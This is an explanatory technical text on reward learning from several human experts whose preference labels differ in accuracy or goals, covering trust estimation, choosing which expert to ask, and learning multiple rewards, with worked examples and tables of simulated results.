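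Estimating a trainer's accuracy can work less well than assuming the right figure from the start, though. When Erskine and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2025, a program that assumed the trainer was right 80% of the time did best when that was true and poorly otherwise. In both studies the game also gave its own reward, so the program had evidence about good actions that didn't come from any trainer. A program that learns only from experts' comparisons lacks that evidence and has to judge each expert against the others.

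### Weighing votes by agreement

In *Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024), every expert labelled every pair of clips, which allows a more direct calculation. Each answer counts as +1 if the expert chose the first clip and −1 if the expert chose the second. If the better clip is equally likely to come first or second and the experts make independent errors, the average product of two experts' answers is (2q_1 − 1)(2q_2 − 1), where q_1 and q_2 are their probabilities of choosing the better clip.

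For Ada and the trainees, the values of 2q − 1 are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4. Ada agrees with each trainee on 68% of the questions, which gives an average product of 0.36. The trainees agree with each other on 58%, which gives 0.16. The program can calculate 0.36 × 0.36 / 0.16 = 0.81 from these averages. This is 0.9 squared, so the program can work out that Ada is right 95% of the time without knowing the correct answer to any question.

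A larger crowd supplies more averages than there are unknown accuracies, so the program looks for the best overall fit. It arranges the averages in a table with a row and a column for each expert, known as the covariance matrix, and computes the table's lead eigenvector. Apart from a common scale, this is the list of numbers, one per expert, whose products come closest to reproducing the table. These numbers then serve as weights:

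combined answer = sign of Σ v_k × (expert k's answer).

In a large crowd, v_k is roughly proportional to 2q_k − 1, so an expert who guesses gets a weight near zero. Parisi and colleagues devised this method, the Spectral Meta-Learner, in 2014. Chhan and colleagues fit an ordinary reward model to the combined answers, as if one person had given them.

Chhan and colleagues tested the weighted vote on simulated experts drawn from B-Pref's model, each with a random mixture of skill, slips and short-sightedness. Most had error rates between 15% and 40%, roughly the range an earlier study measured in people. The experts judged clips from a walking task in crowds of 7, 11 or 15, with 100 crowds of each size. The weighted vote had a lower error rate than the majority vote in about 90% of the crowds, usually by no more than four percentage points. Its advantage was largest in crowds whose members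 differed most in accuracy, and it also beat the most accurate member in nearly all crowds.

Chhan and colleagues then trained controllers with two crowds of 15. In the first crowd, the weighted vote was about four points more accurate than the majority vote. Controllers trained on the weighted vote earned higher rewards than those trained on the majority vote on all three walking and running tasks, and came close to controllers trained on perfect labels on two of them. In the second crowd, the two votes were about equally accurate, and the controllers differed much less. Chhan and colleagues believe that a small gain in label accuracy compounds because it recurs in every round of reward learning. The results are averages over six of ten runs, excluding the two best and the two worst.

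The main practical drawback is that all 15 people in the crowd have to answer every question. They could have labelled 15 times as many pairs if each pair had gone to one person. Chhan and colleagues compared ways of combining the 15 answers but did not test whether spreading them over more pairs would have been better.

The calculation also depends on experts making independent mistakes. Suppose one trainee copies the other. They now agree on every question, so their average product is 1, while each still agrees with Ada 68% of the time. The same arithmetic then gives an estimated accuracy of 100% for the trainees and only 68% for Ada. Real experts could make the same mistakes without copying each other, for example if they all watched from a misleading camera angle or misread the same instruction. The simulated experts all erred more on close pairs, and the weighted vote still worked, but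 they didn't share a mistaken belief about what good behaviour looks like.

### Finding a minority in the weights

The weights can also reveal a group of experts who want something different. Chhan and colleagues tested this with a simulated one-legged robot that could earn one reward for moving forward and another for jumping high. Of 15 simulated experts, 11 judged by forward speed and 4 by height. The robot trained on the average of the two rewards, and the experts compared 100 pairs of its attempts after 25,000 training steps and another 100 pairs after 100,000 steps.

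After 25,000 steps, a weight of about zero separated the two groups. The robot was still bad at running and jumping at the same time, so an attempt that covered more ground often gained less height, and the groups picked different clips. After 100,000 steps, the robot had learned to do both together. Attempts that were good by one standard were usually good by the other, and the weights no longer distinguished the groups.

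Chhan and colleagues repeated the test with 110 experts in the majority and 40 in the minority, and used a program to infer the number of groups. The program fitted bell-shaped curves to the weights and chose how many to use with a standard statistical criterion that penalises extra curves. It found two groups in the early clips and one in the later ones. When the researchers combined the early labels separately within each inferred group, about 1% of the minority's combined labels were wrong by the minority's own reward, and none of the majority's were.

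The learner can therefore detect a minority only if the clips give its members something to disagree about, and Ben would have nothing to disagree about if he saw only fast passes. Detecting a minority doesn't by itself give it any influence. In the single combined vote, members with weights near zero have almost no say, and negative weights turn members' answers into votes for the opposite answer. Chhan and colleagues leave open how training should use the discovery, but suggest learning a separate reward for each group as one possibility.

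### A trust parameter that can be negative

TriTrust-PBRL, a method by Hosseini and colleagues, learns a trust parameter, α_k, for each expert. The experts don't need to answer the same questions.

The formula follows from the Bradley–Terry model, in which the logarithm of the odds that an expert prefers i to j equals the gap R_i − R_j. Now let each expert respond to the gap with a different strength, so that the logarithm of the odds is α_k(R_i − R_j). Converting the odds back into a probability gives

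P(expert k prefers i to j) = σ(α_k(R_i − R_j)).

This is the earlier formula with the rationality coefficient β, except that each expert has a separate coefficient, which the program has to learn. A small positive α_k describes low skill, unlike Crowd-BT's q_k, which describes random slips.

The program adjusts α_k by following the slope of the loss. Write ΔR for R_i − R_j, and let y = 1 if the expert chose i and y = 0 otherwise. The slope with respect to the product α_k ΔR is the prediction minus the outcome, as before. The chain rule multiplies this by ΔR, so

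slope with respect to α_k = Σ [σ(α_k ΔR) − y] ΔR.

Suppose the reward model already ranks the clips correctly, clip i is better by 2 in every pair, and α_k starts at zero. The model then predicts 50% for every choice. A reliable expert picks i 88% of the time, so the average slope is (0.50 − 0.88) × 2 = −0.76. Training moves against the slope, so α_k rises until it reaches 1, where the model also predicts 88% and the slope is zero. A reversed expert picks i 12% of the time, so the slope starts at +0.76 and α_k falls to −1.

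For an expert who guesses, the average slope is zero when α_k = 0. If α_k drifts to 0.5 by chance, the model predicts 73% and the slope is (0.73 − 0.50) × 2 = +0.46, which pushes α_k back down. At −0.5 the slope is −0.46, which pushes it back up. Hosseini and colleagues caution that this describes only the average effect when the reward is held fixed. In training, the program sees small batches of labels and the reward changes at the same time.

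A negative trust value reverses a label's effect on the reward model. For one label, the slope of the loss with respect to the reward gap ΔR is α_k[σ(α_k ΔR) − y]. Suppose Ben's trust is −1, the fast clip's predicted reward is 2 higher than the careful clip's, and he picks the careful clip. The model predicted a 12% chance that he would pick the fast clip, so the slope is −1 × (0.12 − 0) = −0.12. The loss falls as the gap widens, so training on his choice slightly raises the fast clip's score relative to the careful clip's.

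### Why the majority decides the sign

All of this assumed that the reward model already ranked the clips correctly. Training on the labels doesn't guarantee this, because the formula depends only on the product of trust and gap, α_k × ΔR, which stays the same when both change sign. Suppose the fast clip scores 5 and the careful clip 3, with Ada's trust at 1 and Ben's at −1. The formula gives Ada an 88% chance of picking the fast clip and Ben a 12% chance. It gives the same chances if the scores are −5 and −3, with Ada's trust at −1 and Ben's at 1. The two versions therefore fit any set of labels equally well, however large, but a robot trained on the first would learn to hurry, while one trained on the second would learn to hold back.

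Hosseini and colleagues say this ambiguity was recognised in earlier work on ranking fixed lists. A wrong sign turns such a list upside down, and somebody looking at it would probably notice. But when the sign is wrong in a training loop, the controller practises the wrong behaviour and then supplies the clips for the next round of questions.

The labels don't fix the scale either, since doubling every reward and halving every trust value changes no prediction. TriTrust-PBRL maps each trust value to between −1 and 1 with the tanh function, then divides by the largest absolute value among the experts. The expert with the largest absolute value therefore always has a trust value of 1 or −1, which fixes the scale but not the sign.

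The starting point determines whether the model learns the correct ranking or the reverse. Every expert begins with the same small positive trust, which the division turns into 1. The reward model initially scores everything zero, so it predicts 50% for every choice. All labels therefore pull equally hard, and the first step is ordinary pooling. On a pair with a true gap of 2, a reliable expert's labels pull towards the correct ranking with an average strength of 0.5 × (0.88 − 0.12) = 0.38, and a reversed expert's labels pull equally hard the other way. With three reliable experts and one reversed expert, the net pull is 0.76 in the right direction. Swapping those numbers makes it 0.76 in the wrong direction.

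Trust barely changes at this stage because its slope has the gap as a factor, and the gap is still close to zero. As the gaps grow, the program starts to trust the experts who agree with the emerging ranking and to reverse the judgements of those who oppose it, which strengthens the ranking further.

Hosseini and colleagues tested this with invented trajectories and no robot. They counted the sign as correct if the learned reward correlated above 0.5 with the true reward. The table gives the share of 200 runs with the correct sign, both when the learned reward started at zero and when it started with large random differences between trajectories.

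| Experts | Reward starts at zero | Large random start |
|---|---|---|
| Three reliable, one guessing | 100% | 18% |
| Three reliable, one reversed | 100% | 36% |
| One reliable, three reversed | 0% | 62.5% |

With a large random start, the reward model ranks the trajectories arbitrarily before any expert has answered. The program then trusts the experts who happen to agree with that ranking, which can make the ranking persist. Smaller random starts did much less harm. Up to a typical gap of 0.5, about what an ordinary network would start with, at least 92% of runs still had the correct sign whenever reliable experts outnumbered reversed ones.

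Hosseini and colleagues also tried every mix of reliable, guessing and reversed experts in a group of ten. Starting from zero, the program found the correct sign in about 99% of runs when the reliable experts outnumbered the reversed ones, and in about half when the numbers were equal. Guessing experts made little difference except when those two numbers were close. So the method doesn't need most of the group to be reliable, as long as the reliable experts outnumber the reversed ones.

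The trust values also reflected how strongly an expert opposed the others. An expert with β = −0.5 or −0.25 received a negative trust value closer to zero than one with β = −1. When an expert reversed a random half of their answers, the trust value ended near zero because the learner had no consistent direction to reverse.

If the program were told that one particular expert was better than chance, it could in principle work without relying on the majority. Requiring Ada's trust to be positive would rule out the mirror-image solution, and the comparisons that link her to the other experts would fix their signs too. An anonymous index can't provide outside evidence about the reward's direction, which Hosseini and colleagues list as future work.

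### Results on simulated robots

For the main robot experiments, Hosseini and colleagues added trust parameters to PEBBLE and simulated four experts, three with β = 1 and one with β = −1. Only one expert judged each pair of clips, so no method could outvote the reversed expert on any pair. They compared their method with plain PEBBLE, with RIME and MCP from the previous section, and with a controller trained directly on the true reward.

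On Sweep-Into, where a robot arm must sweep an object into a hole, TriTrust-PBRL succeeded about 85% of the time. The controller with the true reward reached 100%, RIME succeeded roughly half as often as TriTrust-PBRL, and PEBBLE and MCP stayed near zero. On Cheetah, a running task, TriTrust-PBRL scored about 800, while RIME, the best of the others, reached at most 570. When the arm had to open a door, TriTrust-PBRL kept a high success rate, while PEBBLE's performance fell sharply. The reported curves are averages over ten runs.

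Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge that RIME and MCP target scattered errors, so they were not designed for a reversed expert. Unlike a low-skilled expert, a reversed one is also wrong most often on the easiest questions. This probably explains why a quarter of the labels could do so much damage, even though RIME had coped with a higher share of contrary answers in the backflip test.

When the fourth expert guessed instead of reversing, the advantage shrank. All the methods learned to sweep, and TriTrust-PBRL finished ahead of RIME after a slower start. On Cheetah, it pulled ahead only in the second half of training. Estimating trust therefore helps most when an expert is consistently wrong. If the worst expert only adds noise, pooling with a good filter can achieve much of the same result.

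In a walking task with two reliable experts and three who guessed, the average score after 500 comparisons was 263. Replacing one of the guessers with an expert who gave reversed answers raised it to 533, because the program could flip those answers back. The same kind of replacement helped in three of the four mixtures where Hosseini and colleagues could check this. By 3,000 comparisons, the difference had mostly disappeared. They used only five runs per mixture, so the exact figures are uncertain.

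### What the ablation shows about the formula

TriTrust-PBRL also applies an extra weight to each expert's labels when the program updates the reward. This weight is the absolute value of the expert's trust divided by the average absolute value across all the experts. Suppose three experts have trust values of 0.9 and a fourth has 0.1. The trust formula alone gives the fourth expert's labels about a ninth of the influence of each other expert's, leaving aside small differences in the prediction error. The extra weight reduces this by another factor of nine, to about one eighty-first. A reversed expert with a trust value of −0.9 gets the same extra weight as an expert with 0.9. When the program updates trust, it ignores the extra weight and treats the reward as fixed, so that neither update interferes with the other.

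Hosseini and colleagues tested the parts of their method by adding them one at a time on the walking task, with two reliable experts, two guessers and one reversed expert. With trust squeezed and rescaled but without the extra weight, the score levelled off at about 550. They attribute this to the two guessers, whose judgements kept shifting the reward model while the learner's trust in them was falling. The full method reached about 950 by 300,000 steps and stayed there.

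They also trained the same reward network with the Dawid–Skene approach, using q_k in place of signed trust. The Dawid–Skene version scored about 400 after 200,000 steps, when the full method was above 800. It later levelled off at around 850, then dropped to roughly 700 near the end of training.

This isn't strong evidence that α_k describes people better than q_k does. The simulated experts had β values of 1, 0 and −1, and Crowd-BT's formula matches them exactly with q_k at 1, 0.5 and 0, so both formulas could represent everyone in the experiment. Without its extra weight, signed trust also scored well below the Dawid–Skene version, 550 against 850. The advantage seems to come mainly from how the full method trains, especially from removing the guessers' influence early. Hosseini and colleagues did not report a version of Dawid–Skene with a similar weight.

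### Versions for language models

Two methods from 2026 apply the same idea to language models, where people compare written answers instead of clips. As Hosseini and colleagues summarise them, RE-PO uses an EM-style procedure to estimate each annotator's reliability and the probability that each label is correct, then gives the more credible labels more influence on the model's training. This is close to Dawid and Skene's 1979 method, except that RE-PO also uses the model's own preferences to estimate which label is right. RGPO estimates each annotator's reliability together with a hidden consensus, and makes larger changes to the model where reliable annotators agree. The hidden consensus rests on the same assumption as the reliable majority in the robot experiments, so an annotator who sincerely disagrees with it will tend to look unreliable.

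### What the estimates depend on

All the robot and game experiments on trust described above used simulated experts. In the TriTrust-PBRL robot runs, each simulated expert also had one fixed β and answered according to the formula the program was fitting. Real people tire, learn the task and change their minds, and some make the same mistakes as their colleagues.

Reliability scores might not solve the problem of slow learning seen in an older test with real people. In *Human Guided Ensemble Learning in StarCraft*, Verstraeten, Rădulescu and colleagues had groups of five advise a program during a one-on-one fight in the video game StarCraft. Each person guided a separate learner by endorsing actions during the first 5 of 200 games, and the five learners voted on each move with equal weight. A group of experienced advisers, all co-authors of the paper, ended up with slightly better results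 than a single experienced adviser, but the single adviser's program learned faster. The paper's preliminary conclusion was that groups did not speed up learning.

Verstraeten and colleagues suspect that the advisers failed to coordinate. The best tactic was to move down, then turn right and shoot from behind some trees. The program applied each piece of advice to a whole row or column of the map, so a single adviser could guide it by being consistent about where to turn. Five advisers who called for the turn at different moments made the combined advice less clear. All five knew the tactic, so a program that estimated their reliability would probably have trusted all of them and had the same problem.

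TriTrust-PBRL also has a gap between its theory and its experiments. Hosseini and colleagues prove that the labels determine the reward and the trust values, apart from scale, sign and an added constant, if two conditions hold. First, the comparisons must link all the trajectories into one network. Second, every two experts must be connected, directly or through other experts, by shared questions about clips of unequal value.

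The proof starts from the fact that two solutions with the same predictions must have the same products α_k ΔR. For each expert, the gaps in one solution must therefore be a fixed multiple of the gaps in the other. Two experts who have judged the same pair must share that multiple, and because a chain of such overlaps connects all the experts, they must all share it. Dividing by the largest trust value then leaves only 1 and −1 as possible multiples.

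In the robot runs, the experts had no questions in common. Suppose Ada judges only clips from the lobby and Ben only clips from the lift. The program could reverse both the ranking of the lift clips and the sign of Ben's trust, leaving Ada and the lobby as they were, without changing any prediction. One reward network scores both places, which makes this reversal less likely because what the network learns from Ada's clips also affects how it scores Ben's. Hosseini and colleagues present this as a reason training can work in practice, not as a guarantee, and say that the effect depends on the network and the data.

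The last restriction is that each expert has one trust value, which applies in every situation. Suppose Ben judges corridors as well as Ada but guesses about lifts, and half of his questions are about each. At a gap of 2 he picks the better clip 69% of the time overall, which corresponds to a trust of about 0.4. The program would give too little weight to his good answers about corridors and too much to his guesses about lifts.

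## The view that the learner should choose which expert to ask

The learner can also use the expert index to choose whom to ask. Suppose Ben judges corridors well but guesses about lifts, while Ada does the reverse, and the learner has 50 questions about each. If it picks an expert at random each time, it gets about 50 useful answers. Even if its fixed trust parameter were estimated perfectly, it could only discard the other 50. If it sends the lift questions to Ada and the corridor questions to Ben, all 100 answers are useful.

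The idea is older than its use in reward learning. *A Survey on Cost Types, Interaction Schemes, and Annotator Performance Models* (2021) covers methods that choose which person should label an item for a classifier, including one that used annotators' salaries as a rough sign of expertise. In APRIL, an early method for training robots, the learner chose its questions carefully but put them all to one expert. Most of the work on choosing the expert in reward learning comes from a group at the University of California, Berkeley, and starts from the problem of Ben and the lifts.

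### Skill that depends on the question

In *The Expertise Problem* (2022), Daniels-Koch and Freedman replace each expert's single rationality coefficient with a function of the two clips:

P(expert k prefers i to j) = σ(β_k(i, j) (R_i − R_j)).

To simulate such experts, they summarise each clip by one or more features, g, and give each expert a centre, c_k, which is the pair of clips that the expert judges best. Skill falls away from the centre along a bell-shaped curve:

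β_k(i, j) = exp(−‖b([g(i), g(j)] − c_k)‖²),

where b sets how quickly it falls.

Suppose g records where in the building a clip was filmed, from 0 at one end to 1 at the other. Ada's centre is a pair of clips both filmed at 0.25, Ben's is a pair both filmed at 0.75, and b is 3. For two clips from 0.25 with a reward gap of 2, Ada has β = 1 and picks the better one 88% of the time, while Ben has β = 0.01 and picks it 51% of the time. If one of the clips comes from 0.75 instead, both experts have β = 0.11 and pick the better clip only 55% of the time, so choosing between them doesn't help.

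Daniels-Koch and Freedman trained PEBBLE with four simulated experts of this kind on two tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and two-legged walking. In the baseline, a random expert answered each question; in the other versions, the program sent it to the expert with the highest β for that pair of clips. They also varied how the program chose the clips. "Disagreement" favours pairs on which several reward models differ. "Similarity" favours pairs with similar features, so that both clips are more likely to fall within one person's expertise. "Hybrid" combines the two. The table gives the average final reward over five runs, with the standard deviation.

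| Who answers | How the program picks clips | Pole balancing | Walking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random expert | Disagreement | 396 ± 338 | 259 ± 186 |
| Most skilled expert | Disagreement | 756 ± 334 | 890 ± 95 |
| Most skilled expert | Similarity | 580 ± 262 | 950 ± 21 |
| Most skilled expert | Hybrid | 794 ± 196 | 939 ± 71 |

On the walking task, asking the right expert more than tripled the reward. The pole-balancing results point the same way but are much less certain, because there were five runs and their results varied widely. Similarity alone did worse than disagreement at pole balancing, which Daniels-Koch and Freedman suggest may be because it favours uninformative questions. Another possible reason is that a program that compares lift clips only with each other, and lobby clips only with each other, gets no direct evidence about how the two places compare. Adding a constant to every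 lift clip's reward would leave all its predictions unchanged.

The program read each β from the simulation rather than learning who was skilled at what, so the experiment measures how much that information would help a program that already had it. Daniels-Koch and Freedman say reading β directly won't be feasible with real people. They suggest estimating expertise by checking how much a person's answers vary across similar questions, or by training a network to predict it alongside the reward model. Hosseini and colleagues cite a 2025 workshop paper by Pavel Czempin, Rachel Freedman and others on estimating annotators' expertise to improve reward learning.

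The problem is easier when decisions have visible outcomes. *Expertise Trees Resolve Knowledge Limitations in Collective Decision-Making* (2023) also deals with experts whose advice is good only in some situations. Its method divides the situations into regions and fits a separate model of the experts in each. After each decision, the program uses the outcome to estimate whose advice was worth following. Such outcomes, like the game's own reward in the Pac-Man study, aren't available to a program that learns only from comparisons.

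### When a less rational expert is worth more

*Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) showed that even when the program knows everybody's β, the person with the highest one is often not the best person to ask. The program represents its current belief as a probability distribution over possible rewards.

1. Draw a pair of items at random.
2. For each expert, work out how the belief would change after either answer, and how far from the truth it would then be on average.
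3. Ask the expert for whom that expected error is lowest.
4. Update the belief with the answer, using Bayes' theorem.

The value of information is the expected reduction in error. The learner uses it to choose which expert to ask but not which question, although Barnett and colleagues note that existing rules for choosing questions could be added.

Suppose the fast clip and the careful clip differ by 3, but the program doesn't know which is better and considers both orders equally likely. An expert with β = 10 almost never errs at this gap, so one answer is enough to tell which clip is better. An expert with β = 0.5 picks the better clip 82% of the time, so one answer leaves an 18% chance that the order is wrong. The more rational expert is therefore more useful to ask at this stage.

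Now suppose the program knows that the fast clip is better, but not by how much. The expert with β = 10 will pick the fast clip every time whether the gap is 1, 3 or 6, so further answers add nothing. The noisier expert's answers do depend on the gap. If 82 of 100 independent answers favour the fast clip, the program can turn the Bradley–Terry formula round:

gap = (1/β) log(p / (1 − p)) = 2 × log(0.82 / 0.18) ≈ 3.

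For a true gap of 3, the table shows how often different experts would pick the fast clip and the typical error in the estimated gap after 100 answers. That error is approximately 1/(β√(100p(1 − p))).

| Expert | Gap of 1 | Gap of 3 | Gap of 6 | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 10 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | no estimate possible |
| β = 0.8 | 69% | 92% | 99% | 0.45 |
| β = 0.5 | 62% | 82% | 95% | 0.5 |
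| β = 0.1 | 52% | 57% | 65% | 2.0 |

Too much noise is also a problem. By this formula, the best expert for measuring a gap of 3 has β = 0.8 and errs 8% of the time. The program wouldn't have to ask anyone the same question a hundred times, because the reward depends on features that many pairs of clips share.

Barnett and colleagues tested the rule on a simulated restaurant recommender. The reward was a weighted sum of cleanliness, vegan food and spiciness, and 21 simulated experts had β values spread evenly from 0 to 4. The test ran for 100 questions and was repeated with 100 different sets of true weights. Choosing the expert by value of information beat always asking the most rational expert, always asking one with β = 1, and asking one at random. The program began with highly rational experts, who could tell it which restaurant was better, and moved to less rational ones as it became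 more certain.

They also proved that the belief converges on the true weights after enough random questions, provided every β is positive and finite and the initial belief doesn't rule those weights out. On average, each answer counts against any set of weights that predicts different answer probabilities from the true ones. Answers from experts with β = 0 rule nothing out, and answers from a perfectly rational expert can't distinguish between two sets of weights that rank every pair the same way.

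It is less clear how often the surprising result would matter with real people. In the restaurant test, the weights ran from −10 to 10 and two of the features from 1 to 10, so gaps of 10 or more were common. At a gap of 10, an expert with β = 1 errs about once in 22,000 answers, so the "less rational" experts in that simulation were extremely accurate on most questions. If everybody had the same goal, an error rate of 16% would explain the agreement figures from language-model projects. An annotator with that error rate is already noisier than the ideal for measuring a gap, and a more skilled person would usually be more informative.

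The errors also have to depend on the size of the gap, so random slips carry no information about it. And the program needs the right β. If it uses 0.5 for someone whose β is 1, about 95% agreement on the fast clip will lead it to estimate a gap of 6 instead of 3.

Finally, some of the information from the noisy experts may be useless to a controller. Barnett and colleagues scored the learned weights by their distance from the true ones, so weights with the right proportions but half the size counted as wrong, even though halving every reward doesn't change which behaviour is best. However, the relative sizes of the gaps between rewards can matter when the controller must choose between actions with uncertain results.

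### Asking or acting

*Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023; journal version 2026) studies that kind of choice. Its model, the hidden-utility bandit, is a version of the "multi-armed bandit", a standard problem in which a gambler chooses between slot machines with unknown payouts and sees the payout from each pull. In the hidden-utility version, the program pulls an arm and sees the item it produces, but not what the item is worth. To find out, it has to give up a turn and ask an expert, who compares two items chosen at random and may charge a fee. The program knows each expert's β and fee, and tries to maximise the total value it collects, with later turns counting for less.

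Their example is a program that recommends AI conferences to a PhD student. There are three types of paper: benchmark, theory and application. In one version of the problem, benchmark papers are worth 5 to the student and theory papers 1, and the program has to find out what application papers are worth.

| Conference | Application | Benchmark | Theory | Average value if application papers are worth 8 | If they are worth 6 |
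|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR | 80% | 0% | 20% | 6.6 | 5.0 |
| ICML | 20% | 80% | 0% | 5.6 | 5.2 |
| AAAI | 20% | 20% | 60% | 3.2 | 2.8 |

The three types rank in the same order in both columns, but the best conference differs. Even if a professor who never makes mistakes confirmed that application papers beat benchmark papers, the program still couldn't choose between ICLR and ICML.

Whether the program should ask depends on how long it has left to use the answer. Suppose it assigns equal probability to values of 8 and 6. Without asking, it should recommend ICLR, for an average of 5.8. With the answer, it would average (6.6 + 5.2)/2 = 5.9, a gain of 0.1 per turn. Asking uses up a turn that would otherwise yield 5.8 on average. If each turn counts 1% less than the one before, the future gains add up to about 9.9, so asking would be worthwhile if one question were enough to determine the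 value. If it took two questions, the program would lose more than it gained.

Freedman and colleagues' method, active teacher selection (ATS), approximates this calculation using a planning algorithm called POMCPOW. The program keeps a set of weighted guesses about what the items are worth and how often each arm produces them. Before each turn, it simulates many sequences of pulls and questions under different guesses, updating its simulated beliefs after each simulated result. Where the detailed simulation ends, the program estimates the remaining value by assuming that it will keep pulling the arm that looks best at that point. It then takes the first step with the highest estimated total, observes the real result and plans again. Barnett and colleagues' rule looks only one question ahead and has no recommendations to make between questions.

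On 20 versions of the conference problem, each run 25 times for 1,000 turns, ATS earned more than programs that explored at random for 50, 100 or 200 turns and then stuck with the conference that looked best. The programs that explored for 100 or 200 turns found the best conference about as often as ATS but lost more value while exploring. A version of ATS that could decide when to ask but not whom earned less and typically failed to identify the best conference.

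The professors in this test had β values of 0, 0.01 and 50. Even at a gap of 7, the one with β = 0.01 picks the better type only 52% of the time, and measuring a gap to within about 1 from that professor's answers would take about 40,000 questions. So the advantage of choosing whom to ask probably came from avoiding the two professors who were guessing or nearly guessing, and had little to do with learning from their mistakes. The comparison also favoured ATS because the programs with fixed schedules estimated the papers' values only from the professor with β = 0.01.

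In a second test, the "experts" were COVID-19 tests and the arms were two vaccines and no vaccine. A symptom survey cost $1.20, an antigen test $42 and a laboratory test $62, and the more expensive tests were more accurate. ATS identified the better vaccine with few tests. But a program that picked arms at random and never tested anybody scored slightly higher on the measure ATS tries to maximise, probably because it avoided the testing costs. Freedman and colleagues point out that a trial also has to find out which vaccine works, and the random program never did.

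### Where the skill estimates come from

Freedman and colleagues also give a way to estimate β. Their method puts the same pair of items to every expert many times and takes the logarithm of each expert's odds of picking the better item. If Ada picks it 95% of the time and Ben 73%, the results are about 2.9 and 1.0. Each result equals the expert's β times the same unknown gap in value between the two items, so Ada's β is about three times Ben's. The method needs at least one pair for which somebody knows which item is better.

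In simulation, they estimated the β values of two experts, whose true values were 0.01 and 1, and rescaled the estimates so that the larger was 1. They describe the estimates as accurate, with a mean squared error of 0.061. This corresponds to a typical error of about 0.25, small enough to distinguish these two experts but not two experts with β values of 0.8 and 1.

Like the methods for estimating trust described earlier, the one in *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026), by Agarwal, Shejole and colleagues, doesn't need a trusted answer. It learns each worker's β together with the rewards. *REALM* (2026), which fine-tunes language models on noisy annotations, learns one reliability number per annotator and ranked the annotators correctly in all 15 of its tests. On tasks with more than two possible answers, its estimates for the reliable annotator were between 0.81 and 0.99, against a true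 value of 0.9. On a task with only two, the estimate fell to 0.28. Preference labels usually have two possible answers, so a similar method might rank the experts correctly but get the values wrong. That would be enough for always asking the most skilled person, but not for calculating the value of information, which depends on the size of β.

An estimate of an expert's skill can also be hard to correct when the program uses it to decide whom to ask. If Ben makes a few early mistakes about corridors, the program stops asking him about them and gets no further evidence that he is good at them. Freedman and colleagues warn that biased estimates could lead a program to ask some groups of people too rarely, because rationality scores might correlate with seniority, education or cultural background.

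### Experts who are busy, or who want something else

In all these simulations, the chosen expert answers at once, however often the program has asked before. In practice, Ada might be in a meeting, and a robot in training would have to wait for her or settle for Ben. Her judgements might also get worse as she answers more questions. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers whether changes in a rater's state during the work systematically distort the labels. A program that sends every difficult question to its best expert would tire that person fastest, and a fixed β would not reflect the decline.

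The calculation also assumes that the experts share a goal. Barnett and colleagues leave the case of experts with different rewards to future work, and Freedman and colleagues leave the question of how to combine different values to social choice theory, the study of collective decisions. A result with real labels suggests that the assumption matters, although it concerns choosing questions instead of people. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) first tested several methods in simulation, where choosing the questions often helped. On comparisons from a real crowd, none of the methods did better with chosen questions than with random ones, and none predicted the labels well. The paper suggests that this happened because the crowd's labels came from several distinct sets of preferences.

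If Ada and Ben have opposite preferences of equal strength and the program asks them equally often, their answers cancel, as in pooling. As answers accumulate, the program's estimate that the clips are equally good becomes more certain, which makes it less likely to ask again. If the program starts out treating Ada as the expert on lobbies, it sends her all the questions about lobbies and learns to value speed. Ben is then never asked about lobbies, so there are no labels from him to examine. With pooling or a low trust value, his labels would stay on file, and somebody could later notice that they follow a pattern.

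## The view that disagreement comes from different goals, so several rewards should be learned

If Ada wants speed and Ben wants caution, one reward can't describe both of them. Suppose each expert's rewards for the fast clip and the careful one differ by 2, in opposite directions, and each expert answers half the questions about the lobby. A single reward learns a gap of zero and predicts every answer with 50% probability, so the average loss is 0.69 per label. Learning a separate reward for each expert raises the predicted probability of that expert's preferred clip to 88% and lowers the average loss to 0.37. Almost half of the apparent randomness under the single reward was a consistent difference between the two experts. Averaging their labels, or trusting Ben less, loses that information.

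Supporters of this view therefore fit several rewards. Some do so without telling the learner which expert gave each judgement, and how much can then be learned depends on what they ask people to do.

### Rankings instead of pairs

*Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (Myers, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot that must put a banana on one of three shelves. The middle shelf is for fruit but is full, so something may fall. The top shelf has space but holds cooked meals, and the bottom shelf is nearly empty but usually holds toys. People disagree about which shelf is best, and a single reward fitted to all their answers may suit none of them.

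The learner assumes M different rewards, each a weighted sum of features measured from the clip. Reward m accounts for a share α_m of the answers. The learner estimates both the rewards and the shares from answers that aren't labelled by person. Myers and colleagues decided against sorting the answers by person, partly because each person would supply too little data. They also point out that one person can have several goals. For example, a driver who is usually timid may drive aggressively when in a hurry.

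Instead of choosing between two clips, the expert ranks K of them. The Plackett–Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices, in which the expert picks the best clip, then the best of those left, and so on. If clip 1 comes first and clip K last,

P(ranking) = Π_k [ exp(R_k) / (exp(R_k) + exp(R_{k+1}) + … + exp(R_K)) ].

Suppose the fast clip scores 5, the careful clip 3 and waiting at the door 1. The fast clip comes first 87% of the time, and the careful clip then beats waiting 88% of the time, so this ranking has a probability of 76%. With only two clips, the formula is the Bradley–Terry model. With several rewards, the probability is a weighted average:

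P(ranking) = Σ_m α_m P_m(ranking),

where P_m is the probability under reward m.

Rankings can show that experts fall into groups when pairwise comparisons can't. Suppose half of all answers favour the fast clip over the careful one. The experts may all be indifferent, or half may prefer each clip, and repeating the question won't show which. Suppose the learner instead asks for a ranking of two fast clips and two careful ones. Indifferent experts rank them at random, so the two fast clips take the top two places or the bottom two in a third of the rankings. With experts like Ada and Ben, this happens about 70% of the time. If the learner split each ranking into its six pairs, each clip in a pair would again win half the time. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), which also trains robots from rankings, notes that splitting them this way loses their joint structure.

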